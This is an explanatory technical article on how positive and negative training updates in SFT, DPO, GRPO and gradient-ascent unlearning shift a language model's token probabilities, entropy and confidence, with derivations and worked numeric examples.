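# How Positive and Negative Training Signals Change a Language Model's Confidence

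## Confidence, and the training methods that raise or lower it

Finetuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, solve mathematics problems or forget private records. Most methods repeat two operations over many examples. A positive update raises the probability that the model gives to an answer, and a negative update lowers it. Because a model's probabilities must sum to one, either update also changes the probability of answers that aren't in the training example. For example, *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) found that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make it much more likely to say "Yes".

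### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit $z_i$ and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

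If a model's vocabulary had only four words, with logits of 3 for "No", 2 for "Yes", 1 for "Never" and 0 for "Maybe", softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. If training lowered only the logit of "Never", "No" and "Yes" would both become more likely, and "No" would stay about 2.7 times as likely as "Yes". Softmax alone therefore does not explain the puzzle. The explanation must also involve changes to the other logits, which occur because all the tokens share the network's parameters.

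An answer usually runs to many tokens. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer $y$ is the product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.36. Two hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each make an answer with probability below one in a billion, even though each token is likely. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) measures a model's confidence in an answer by tracking the answer's log-probability through training. Researchers can feed the model the answer's text and read off the probability of each token, without waiting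 for the model to produce that answer itself.

Confidence in this sense applies to an exact string. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, and a model can become less confident in one while remaining just as likely to agree.

### Narrow, wide, right and wrong

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over answers. The formula is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It gives zero when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum when every answer is equally likely. Entropy does not depend on which answers are true, as three imaginary models show when someone asks them for the capital of Australia:

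| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Model C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 |

Models A and B have equally narrow distributions, but B's most likely answer is wrong. Model C has a much wider distribution, but its most likely answer is correct, so a user who always takes the top answer does as well with C as with A.

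Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and measuring it takes many questions. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.94 on each of a hundred questions. If about 94 of those answers are right, the model is well calibrated at that level, but if only 70 are right, it is overconfident. A training method that lowers entropy may improve or worsen calibration, depending on whether accuracy rises to match the increase in confidence.

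### Four kinds of training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the GRPO method described below, puts a range of finetuning methods into one form. Leaving aside an average over the tokens of the answer, each update follows

$$c \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more likely. The coefficient $c$ scales this step, and its sign determines whether $y$ gains or loses probability.

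| Method | Usual source of answers | Coefficient $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | people or another model | always 1 |
| DPO | a stored set of pairs | positive for the preferred answer, negative for the rejected one |
| REINFORCE and GRPO | the model itself, during training | the advantage, of either sign |
| Gradient ascent unlearning | the text to be forgotten | always −1 |

**Supervised finetuning** shows the model a good answer and raises its probability. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of that answer:

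$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

It reaches its floor of zero when the model gives the answer a probability of one. No example tells the model what to avoid.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains on pairs, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. They began with the older method's goal, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the language model as it stood after supervised finetuning. A constant $\beta$ sets how much straying from it costs. The model that best meets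 this goal is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues then assumed, following the standard Bradley-Terry model of choice, that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model and its reference:

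$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y^+) - d(y^-)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $d(y)$ is the difference between an answer's log-probability under the model and under the reference. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the quantity in square brackets is the margin. The loss falls as the margin grows. Each step applies a positive update to the preferred answer and a negative one to the rejected answer, with coefficients $+\beta w$ and $-\beta w$, where $w = \sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$. At the start the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero and $w$ is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 20 brings $w$ down to about 0.12, so the updates shrink once the model has separated the pair. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight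 can make the model degenerate.

**Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward** suits mathematics and code, where a program can mark the answer. The model samples an answer $y$, the program returns a reward $r$, and the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, uses the loss

$$L_{\text{REINFORCE}} = -(r - b)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The baseline $b$ is usually an average reward, and the difference $r - b$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The baseline therefore affects which answers training makes less likely. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a wrong answer has a coefficient of zero, so the model never receives a negative update. Once the algorithm subtracts the average, every wrong answer produces a negative update, unless all the answers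 were wrong.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same question and takes its baseline from the group. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the $G$ answers in the group. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven are right, the right ones get +0.38 and the single wrong one −2.65. When all eight are right, or all wrong, no answer beats the average and the group teaches nothing. Some researchers reward wrong answers with 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), and others with −1, as do Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Under GRPO the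 choice makes no difference, because the normalization yields the same advantages either way. The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. As Lambert points out, it gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

The full GRPO objective, which training maximizes, adds two restraints:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\!\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

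The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good answer's probability further once the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, or to lower a bad answer's probability further once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Implementations usually apply this token by token. The last term penalizes distance from the reference model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. According to Lambert, many recent reasoning models are trained without this penalty.

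**Gradient ascent unlearning** aims to remove the influence of particular text, such as a private record or a copyrighted book. It takes the supervised loss and flips the sign:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains the rationale for gradient ascent. If lowering the prediction loss taught the model the text, raising it should roughly reverse that learning. The paper also identifies a weakness. Gradient ascent minimizes the logarithm of the text's probability, which has no lower bound. The logarithm is −6.9 at a probability of one in a thousand and −13.8 at one in a million, and training can always lower it further. The coefficient is −1 whether the text has a probability of 0.9 or almost zero, so gradient ascent lacks DPO's fading weight. Many developers therefore combine it with a positive term on text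 that the model should keep. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists another option alongside gradient ascent, which is to run DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer.

### Whose answers the model trains on

Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. Lambert explains that researchers working on preferences often use "on-policy" more loosely, to include answers from the same model at an earlier stage, for instance just before preference training began.

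Whether an answer is on-policy or off-policy affects how probable it is when the update is applied. A model mostly samples answers that it already gives a fair amount of probability. Ren and Sutherland observe that answers written by people or other models tend to have low probability under the model, so a negative update on them lowers a probability that was already small. Unlearning is an exception because the model has already trained on the off-policy text it is meant to forget, and may give that text a high probability at the outset.

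On-policy data can help even when every update is positive. *DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment in which a small model was trained only on correct sampled answers. One version used samples from the starting model throughout, and the other used samples from the model as it changed. The two scored about the same early on, while their samples were still similar, but the on-policy version scored clearly higher later.

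### Counting success over several attempts

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, to check whether a model can still produce other good answers. Accuracy on a single attempt cannot show this. Suppose a test has two problems. A model that always solves the first and never the second scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves each problem on 40% of attempts scores lower at pass@1, with 40%, but much higher at pass@8, with about 98%.

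To reduce noise, Zhu and colleagues draw $n$ answers per problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that $k$ answers chosen at random from the $n$ sampled include a correct one. The researchers take $k$ as high as 256. They treat pass@1 as a sign of how reliably the model uses its knowledge, and pass@$k$ at large $k$ as a sign of how well it can still find correct answers over many attempts.

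### Four accounts of the side effects

Researchers have offered four main accounts of how these updates go wrong.

- **Squeezing.** Ren and Sutherland argue that a negative update, above all on an answer that was already unlikely, drains probability from almost every answer and moves it into the likeliest one.
- **Similarity.** Razin and colleagues trace the harm to pairs in which the model represents the good and the bad answer so similarly that pushing one down drags the other with it.
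- **An undetermined overall level.** A loss such as DPO's depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, so it can improve while both answers become less likely.
- **Narrowing by positive updates.** Zhu and colleagues find that rewarding correct answers concentrates the model on the few it has already sampled, while penalizing its wrong answers preserves most of its variety.

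## What one update does to the probability of every answer

When training penalizes "Never", a gradient step also changes the logits of "No" and "Yes", by amounts that depend on how likely each word already was. The four accounts do not differ on how to calculate these amounts. The calculation covers the simplest case, in which the model makes a single choice from a fixed list of answers and training can change each answer's logit independently.

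### The gradient of the softmax

The log-probability of an answer $y$ is its own logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to any logit $z_j$ is $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just $p_j$. Raising $z_y$ therefore changes $\log p_y$ at the rate $1 - p_y$, and raising any other logit $z_j$ changes it at the rate $-p_j$. In vector form,

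$$\nabla_z \log p_y = e_y - p$$

where $p$ lists the probabilities of all the answers and $e_y$ is the one-hot vector of $y$, with a 1 in $y$'s place and 0 everywhere else. A positive update of size $\eta$ adds $\eta(e_y - p)$ to the logits, and a negative update subtracts it:

| | Logit of $y$ | Logit of every other answer $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive update | $+\eta(1-p_y)$ | $-\eta p_j$ |
| Negative update | $-\eta(1-p_y)$ | $+\eta p_j$ |

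Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, points out that these changes sum to zero, so an update moves the logits relative to one another but leaves their average unchanged. Li also derives the length of the step, $\eta\sqrt{1 - 2p_y + \sum_k p_k^2}$, which is larger when $y$ is unlikely. Li calls the pattern self-regulating because updates on an answer shrink as the model becomes confident in it. This is true of positive updates, but each negative update makes $y$ less likely and brings $1 - p_y$ closer to 1, so the next one lowers $y$'s logit by more.

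### The likelier answer gains on the less likely one

Take two answers $i$ and $j$ that the update does not mention. The logarithm of their ratio is the gap between their logits, $z_i - z_j$. A negative update on some third answer raises the first logit by $\eta p_i$ and the second by $\eta p_j$, which gives the ratio rule:

$$\Delta \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = \eta\,(p_i - p_j)$$

When training penalizes any third answer, the more likely of answers $i$ and $j$ becomes more likely relative to the other. A positive update to a third answer has the opposite effect. The ratio of their probabilities stays the same only when $i$ and $j$ are equally likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the same ordering for GRPO: when training penalizes a token other than the most likely one, the most likely token's logit rises the most.

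The rule does not depend on whether $i$ or $j$ is correct. How much this matters depends on how often the model's top choice is a good one. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model the reference solutions to 1,000 problems and compared each next token with the model's own ranking. The model's top choice matched the reference 84% of the time, and one of its top eight choices matched 97% of the time. The researchers treat the other 16% of reference tokens as valid reasoning that a model loses if it puts all its probability on its top choice. That probably overstates the loss, since a solution can use different wording from the reference and still be right.

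Gaining on a rival is also not the same as gaining probability. Ren and Sutherland prove two guarantees for a negative update of any size: the penalized answer becomes less likely, and the likeliest of the remaining answers becomes more likely. The fate of the others depends on the distribution. For a small negative update on $y$, each untouched answer changes by

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

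The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same answer, and it is high when the model already puts most of its probability on a few answers. An answer that wasn't penalized becomes more likely only if its probability plus the penalized answer's probability exceeds this sum. Most of the other answers gain if the penalized answer was likely, but perhaps only the model's favorite gains if the penalized answer was unlikely and the favorite is strong.

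### Four answers, worked through

Suppose a model gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Training penalizes D with $\eta = 1$, a large step that makes the movements easy to see. To find the new probabilities, multiply each old one by $e$ to the power of its logit change, then divide by the total, which here is 1.544:

| Answer | Before | Change in logit | Before × $e^{\text{change}}$ | After |
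|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 1.093 | 0.708 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.321 | 0.208 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.019 | 0.013 |

The logits of B and C rose, but both answers became less likely because A's logit rose more. A's probability increased by 0.108, of which only 0.037 came from D. The other 0.071 came from B and C, although the training example mentioned neither of them. Entropy fell from 1.03 to 0.81 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms).

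Penalizing A instead has the opposite effect on entropy. The next table sets out both signs for the likeliest and the least likely answer, with the probabilities of A, B, C and D in order:

| | Update on A (0.60 before) | Update on D (0.05 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.729, 0.159, 0.074, 0.039; entropy **0.84** | 0.443, 0.262, 0.122, 0.174; entropy **1.27** |
| Penalize | 0.454, 0.362, 0.125, 0.059; entropy **1.15** | 0.708, 0.208, 0.072, 0.013; entropy **0.81** |

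Whether an update narrows or widens the distribution depends on both its sign and how likely the answer already was. Rewarding A or penalizing D narrows the distribution, and the opposite updates widen it. A claim that negative updates sharpen a model, or that they keep it varied, is incomplete unless it specifies how likely the penalized answers were.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, locate the dividing line. For a small update on $y$ with coefficient $c$, positive or negative, entropy $H$ changes at the rate $-c\,\Phi(p_y)$, where

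$$\Phi(p) = p(\log p + H) - \sum_k p_k^2(\log p_k + H)$$

They prove that $\Phi$ crosses zero at exactly one probability, which always lies above $e^{-H}$. Rewarding an answer above this threshold lowers entropy, and rewarding one below it raises entropy. Penalties do the reverse. In the example the threshold is about 0.48, so only A is above it. Penalizing B therefore narrows the distribution, as penalizing D does, even though B is the model's second choice and five times as likely as D. With $\eta = 1$, penalizing B lowers entropy to 0.72, further than penalizing D does.

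A penalty can spread probability more evenly over all the answers while concentrating it among those that were not penalized. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a negative update never raises the entropy of the unpenalized answers, once their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. When A is penalized, it loses 0.146 to the other answers, and total entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.15. But the entropy among B, C and D falls from 0.90 to 0.85, because B gains more than its proportional share. Two researchers could therefore correctly report opposite effects of the same update if one measured entropy over all the answers and the other measured it only over the alternatives to A.

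Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the placement of penalties matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and did not change the positive updates. When they shifted the penalties toward positions where the model was confident, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 26.8% to 30.6%, and pass@32 rose from 52.2% to 59.5%. Shifting the same penalties toward uncertain positions barely changed either score (27.5% and 52.6%). The experiment sorted positions by entropy rather than tokens by probability, but a token sampled at a confident position is usually a likely one. The result is consistent with the table, though accuracy can improve for reasons other than entropy.

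### Losses on log p and losses on p

So far the update has followed the gradient of $\log p_y$, as supervised finetuning, DPO and gradient ascent unlearning all do. Some objectives use the probability itself. By the chain rule, the gradient of $p_y$ is the gradient of $\log p_y$ multiplied by $p_y$:

$$\nabla_z\, p_y = p_y\,(e_y - p)$$

Every logit moves in the same direction as before, and the ratio rule still holds, with $\eta p_y$ in place of $\eta$. What changes is how hard the update pushes on an unlikely answer:

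| Probability of $y$ | Push on $y$'s logit, loss on $\log p$ | Push on $y$'s logit, loss on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The difference is large for negative updates. Penalizing D three times with a loss on $\log p$ and $\eta = 1$ raises A from 0.60 to 0.71, then 0.81, then 0.90, although A is never rewarded. By the third step D has a probability of only 0.003, but the update still lowers its logit by 0.997. Three penalties with a loss on $p$ raise A only to 0.62 and lower D only to 0.041. DPO's weight $w$ does not provide the same protection, because it depends on the margin and not on how unlikely the rejected answer was at the start.

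Zhu and colleagues analyze negative updates using a loss on $p$ rather than $\log p$. In their formula, a penalty on token $y$ raises the logit of each alternative $j$ in proportion to $p_y p_j$, so penalties on unlikely tokens have very small effects. They extend the analysis to GRPO on the grounds that its clipping and advantages leave the direction of the update unchanged. The direction does carry over, but penalties on unlikely tokens are no longer so small, because at the first step the denominator of GRPO's ratio $\rho$ cancels the factor $p_y$. Luo and colleagues give the GRPO update as $\eta$ times the advantage times $(e_y - p)$, which is the $\log p$ form. The update shrinks only as the ratio falls, and clipping then cuts it off.

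For positive updates, a push that fades on unlikely answers has a cost, because an unlikely answer may be exactly what the model needs to learn. It may also be an error in the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, join the two losses into one family,

$$L_\alpha = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

whose push on the target logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes the usual $-\log p$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is a loss on $p$. The factor $1-p$ measures the model's error, and $p^\alpha$ acts as a gate that lets through less of the error when the model finds the target implausible. Their own method opens the gate when the model's distribution is spread out and partly closes it when the model is sure of something else.

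Such losses are now commonly used. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trains models on long reasoning examples with both $-\log p$ and $-p$, and describes $-p$ as recently popularized. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compares a range of losses and finds that $-\log p$ puts most of its weight on tokens with a probability below one half, while a loss such as $-p^2$ puts most of its weight on those above one half.

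*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a reason to treat positive and negative rewards differently when the answers come from another source. The training objective contains the ratio $x$ of the model's probability to the source's probability. It is convenient to replace $x$ with $1 + \log x$, which is never greater than $x$. For an answer with a positive reward, this replacement gives a lower bound on the true objective, so raising it also raises the minimum value the true objective can have. The logarithm also keeps a strong push on good answers to which the model assigns low probability. A negative reward reverses the inequality, so the replacement gives an upper bound, which training can raise indefinitely while the true objective barely changes.

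### The average on-policy update

With on-policy training the model also decides how often each answer comes up. It samples answer $y$ with probability $p_y$, and the update on $y$ has the coefficient $r_y$, its reward. Averaged over the samples, logit $j$ moves by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta \sum_y p_y\, r_y\,(\mathbf{1}[j=y] - p_j) = \eta\, p_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 when $j$ is the sampled answer and 0 otherwise, and $\bar r = \sum_y p_y r_y$ is the average reward. The same algebra shows that a baseline, although it can flip the sign of individual updates, leaves the average update unchanged, because it drops out of $r_j - \bar r$. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the formula for language models, with the advantage in place of $r_j - \bar r$.

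The factor $p_j$ makes the average on-policy update behave like a loss on $p$, even though each sampled answer receives the full $\log p$ push. A wrong answer with a probability of one in a thousand gets a strong push when it appears, but it appears only about once in a thousand samples. If the same answer is in a stored dataset, it gets that push on every pass through the data, however unlikely it has become. This is one reason to expect off-policy penalties to cause more trouble than on-policy ones.

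Suppose only B is right in the example, and it earns a reward of 1 while the other answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.25. With $\eta = 1$, B's logit rises by 0.19, while the logits of A, C and D fall by 0.15, 0.025 and 0.0125. The new probabilities of A, B, C and D are about 0.535, 0.313, 0.101 and 0.051. A's logit falls the most because the model produces A most often. C and D become very slightly more likely, although they are wrong and their logits fell. More generally, entropy tends to fall when the more likely answers also earn higher rewards, a relationship that researchers express as a covariance.

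The factor $p_j$ also slows the learning of rare good answers. If D were the only right answer, the same average update would raise its probability only from 0.050 to 0.053. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that, for a single choice with known rewards and $\eta = 2/5$, the gap between the model's expected reward and the best possible one is at most $5/(t\,c_t^2)$ after $t$ steps, where $c_t$ is the lowest probability the best answer has had so far. Training in this setting eventually reaches the best answer, but if $c_t$ falls to a tenth of its value, the bound becomes a hundred times larger. Actual training works from a limited number of samples, so it may also never draw the good answer.

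### What the single choice leaves out

In a real model, logits are not free to move separately. They all come from the same parameters, which also serve every other prompt. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of training on one prompt $x_u$ on the model's answers to another prompt $x_o$ as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

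For a positive update, $\mathcal{G}$ is $p - e_y$, the softmax gradient with its sign reversed because training lowers a loss. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The middle factor, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much the parameters that affect one prompt's logits also affect the other's. For example, when a classifier of handwritten digits learns from a 4, it also raises the probability of "4" on images of a 9. The single-choice calculation assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect others, and that the gradient on one logit changes only that logit. The calculation is exact, up to a rescaling of $\eta$, for one prompt in a network where training changes only the last layer.

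When a preference pair consists of two single tokens for the same prompt, the positive update on "No" adds $e_{\text{No}} - p$ to the logits and the negative update on "Never" adds $p - e_{\text{Never}}$. DPO gives them equal weight, so the two $p$ terms cancel. The logit of "No" rises, the logit of "Never" falls by the same amount, and the logit of "Yes" does not change. "Yes" should therefore become less likely relative to "No" at every step. But Razin and colleagues saw "Yes" become much more likely, so the cause has to be spillover through the shared parameters.

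An answer is also a sequence of tokens, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients for those tokens, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains. Each token has its own softmax over the whole vocabulary. A penalty on a wrong solution pushes down every token in it, including the sound early steps, which also lowers the probability of any correct solution that begins with the same words. The table of four answers applies separately at each position, so one negative update may widen the distribution at some positions and narrow it at others.

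The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers commonly train language models with Adam. This optimizer divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, so if all the gradients shrink together, the steps stay about the same size. A loss on $p$ can therefore reduce the influence of unlikely answers relative to other examples in the same batch, but the small pushes in the table do not necessarily produce small steps.

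Despite these omissions, the calculation predicts a good deal about real training. In *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) derived the same entropy formula as Luo and colleagues and found that its predictions closely matched the entropy changes they measured at individual token positions during reinforcement learning. A small fraction of the updates accounted for a large share of the total effect, so an average over all tokens can hide the few that most narrow or widen the model's probability distribution. The comparison covers only positions where training applied an update, so it doesn't show what happens to prompts that were not in the batch.

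## The view that negative updates squeeze probability into the likeliest answer

Preference datasets usually contain rejected answers that the model would rarely write. Ren and Sutherland argue that penalizing such answers explains why DPO often makes good answers less likely. Each penalty causes a squeezing effect, which moves probability from almost all the other answers, including the preferred one, to the most likely answer.

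### How one update spreads

The previous section gave Ren and Sutherland's three-factor formula for how one update changes the model's other predictions. The residual $\mathcal{G}$ determines the direction and strength of the update, the kernel $\mathcal{K}$ transfers its effect from one example to another, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Ren and Sutherland use the kernel's size to measure how similar two examples are for a given model.

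The factor $\mathcal{A}$ depends only on the model's current predictions $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$$

Softmax normalization subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each answer's logit change. An answer therefore becomes more likely only if its logit change is greater than that average.

Answers with many tokens add a complication, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Ren and Sutherland handle this through teacher forcing, the standard practice of feeding the model the example's own earlier tokens during training instead of letting it write them. The prompt and answer then form a single fixed input, $\chi$, and each position is a separate prediction. The change at position $m$ of an observed answer $\chi_o$ adds up the influence of all $L$ tokens in the training answer $\chi_u$:

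$$[\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o)]_m \approx -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} [\mathcal{A}(\chi_o)]_m\, [\mathcal{K}(\chi_o, \chi_u)]_{m,l}\, [\mathcal{G}(\chi_u)]_l$$

The kernel now compares answers as well as prompts, so the formula also covers how learning one answer changes the model's confidence in another answer to the same question. DPO has two such sums with separate kernels, one for the preferred answer and one with the opposite sign for the rejected answer.

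The formula describes a single step, but finetuning takes thousands. To reason about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. The kernel can grow or shrink, as long as the examples it links most strongly stay roughly the same. They checked this directly on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The kernel's overall size kept changing, but the ranking of influences was fairly steady after the early epochs (passes through the training data). The kernel takes too much compute to calculate for language models, so they estimated a lower bound on its size from the observed changes in log-probability. That bound was also fairly stable, which is weaker support than a direct measurement.

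### Learning one answer first raises similar answers

Ren and Sutherland tested the formula on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, and chose 500 of these as probes. For each probe prompt, they prepared other answers, including rephrasings, answers to different prompts, an unrelated English sentence and scrambled words. Every 25 updates, they measured the model's log-probability for each kind of answer.

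During supervised finetuning on the preferred answers, the models became steadily more confident in those answers. Confidence in the rejected answers, the rephrasings and even the unrelated sentence rose slightly at first and then fell, although the models never trained on them. The formula can explain this pattern. Early in training the residual is large, so the upward push on the preferred answer also raises the probability of similar text. As the model learns the preferred answer, the residual shrinks and this effect weakens. The downward pressure on every other answer remains, because the probabilities must sum to one.

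The results for scrambled words support this explanation. Scrambled words barely resemble the training answers, so they should receive almost no upward push, and their log-probability fell from the start. The timing of the peaks also fits, because confidence in the unrelated sentences generally began to fall earlier than confidence in preferred answers from the test set, which look more like the training answers.

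Two texts can be similar in this sense without having similar meanings. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on text that ChatGPT had written, other text by ChatGPT became more likely, whatever its content. They suggest that a language model has favorite phrases that act like a fingerprint.

Preferred answers to other training questions, by contrast, kept becoming more likely, even as replies to the wrong question. Training makes such an answer more likely both because it resembles the right answer and because the model also learns it alongside its own question. Ren and Sutherland propose that this contributes to hallucination, because a model may answer one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

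In his doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which extends this work, Ren (2025) calls the explanation hypothetical and limits it to one kind of hallucination. In his example, a model is asked to write code that calculates an F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy, with the software library scikit-learn. The model imports a function called "fscore", which the library doesn't contain, though the word may well appear in online discussions of F1 scores. The finetuning experiments tracked the probability of mismatched answers and did not count false statements, so they show that the proposed mechanism exists but not how many hallucinations it causes.

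### Why a penalty helps the likeliest answer

Supervised finetuning lowers the probability of other answers only gradually. A negative update can lower it much faster. Ren and Sutherland prove part of why this happens in a simple classifier where training changes only the last layer.

Suppose training penalizes answer $y$ with a step of size $\eta$. Softmax multiplies each answer's probability by a growth factor $g$ and then divides by the average factor:

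$$\frac{p_i^{\text{new}}}{p_i} = \frac{g_i}{\sum_j p_j g_j}, \qquad g_y = e^{-\eta(1-p_y)}, \qquad g_j = e^{\eta p_j} \ \text{ for } j \neq y$$

An answer gains probability only if its factor is above the average. The penalized answer always loses probability because only its factor is below one. The likeliest of the other answers has the largest factor, so it always gains. This proves the two guarantees from the previous section.

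Ren gives an intuitive reason for the second guarantee. Training can make an answer less likely by lowering its logit or by increasing the softmax denominator. Because the exponential function is steepest at high values, raising the highest logit increases the denominator fastest.

The fate of the remaining answers depends on the distribution. Ren and Sutherland describe three trends, which they present as general tendencies:

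- Likely answers tend to gain probability, and unlikely ones tend to lose it.
- The effect is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few answers.
- The effect is stronger when the penalized answer was already unlikely.

The previous section's small-step condition explains these trends. An unpenalized answer gains probability only if its probability plus the penalized answer's exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities. With fifty equally likely answers, that sum is 0.02 and any two answers have a combined probability of 0.04, so every unpenalized answer gains. If one answer has a probability of 0.9, the sum is above 0.81, but any two of the other answers have a combined probability of at most 0.1. Penalizing one of them therefore lowers the others too and raises only the favorite.

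Ren and Sutherland illustrated the trends with a classifier that had 50 classes and random features, applying one negative update in each case:

| Starting distribution | Penalized class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Almost flat, about 0.02 per class | 42 | The other classes gain about equally |
| High for classes 5 to 11, low elsewhere | 11, the likeliest | Classes 6, 9 and 10 gain, and the rest barely change |
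| High for classes 5 to 11, low elsewhere | 42, at about 0.00001 | Class 11 gains, and all the others fall, including 6, 9 and 10 |

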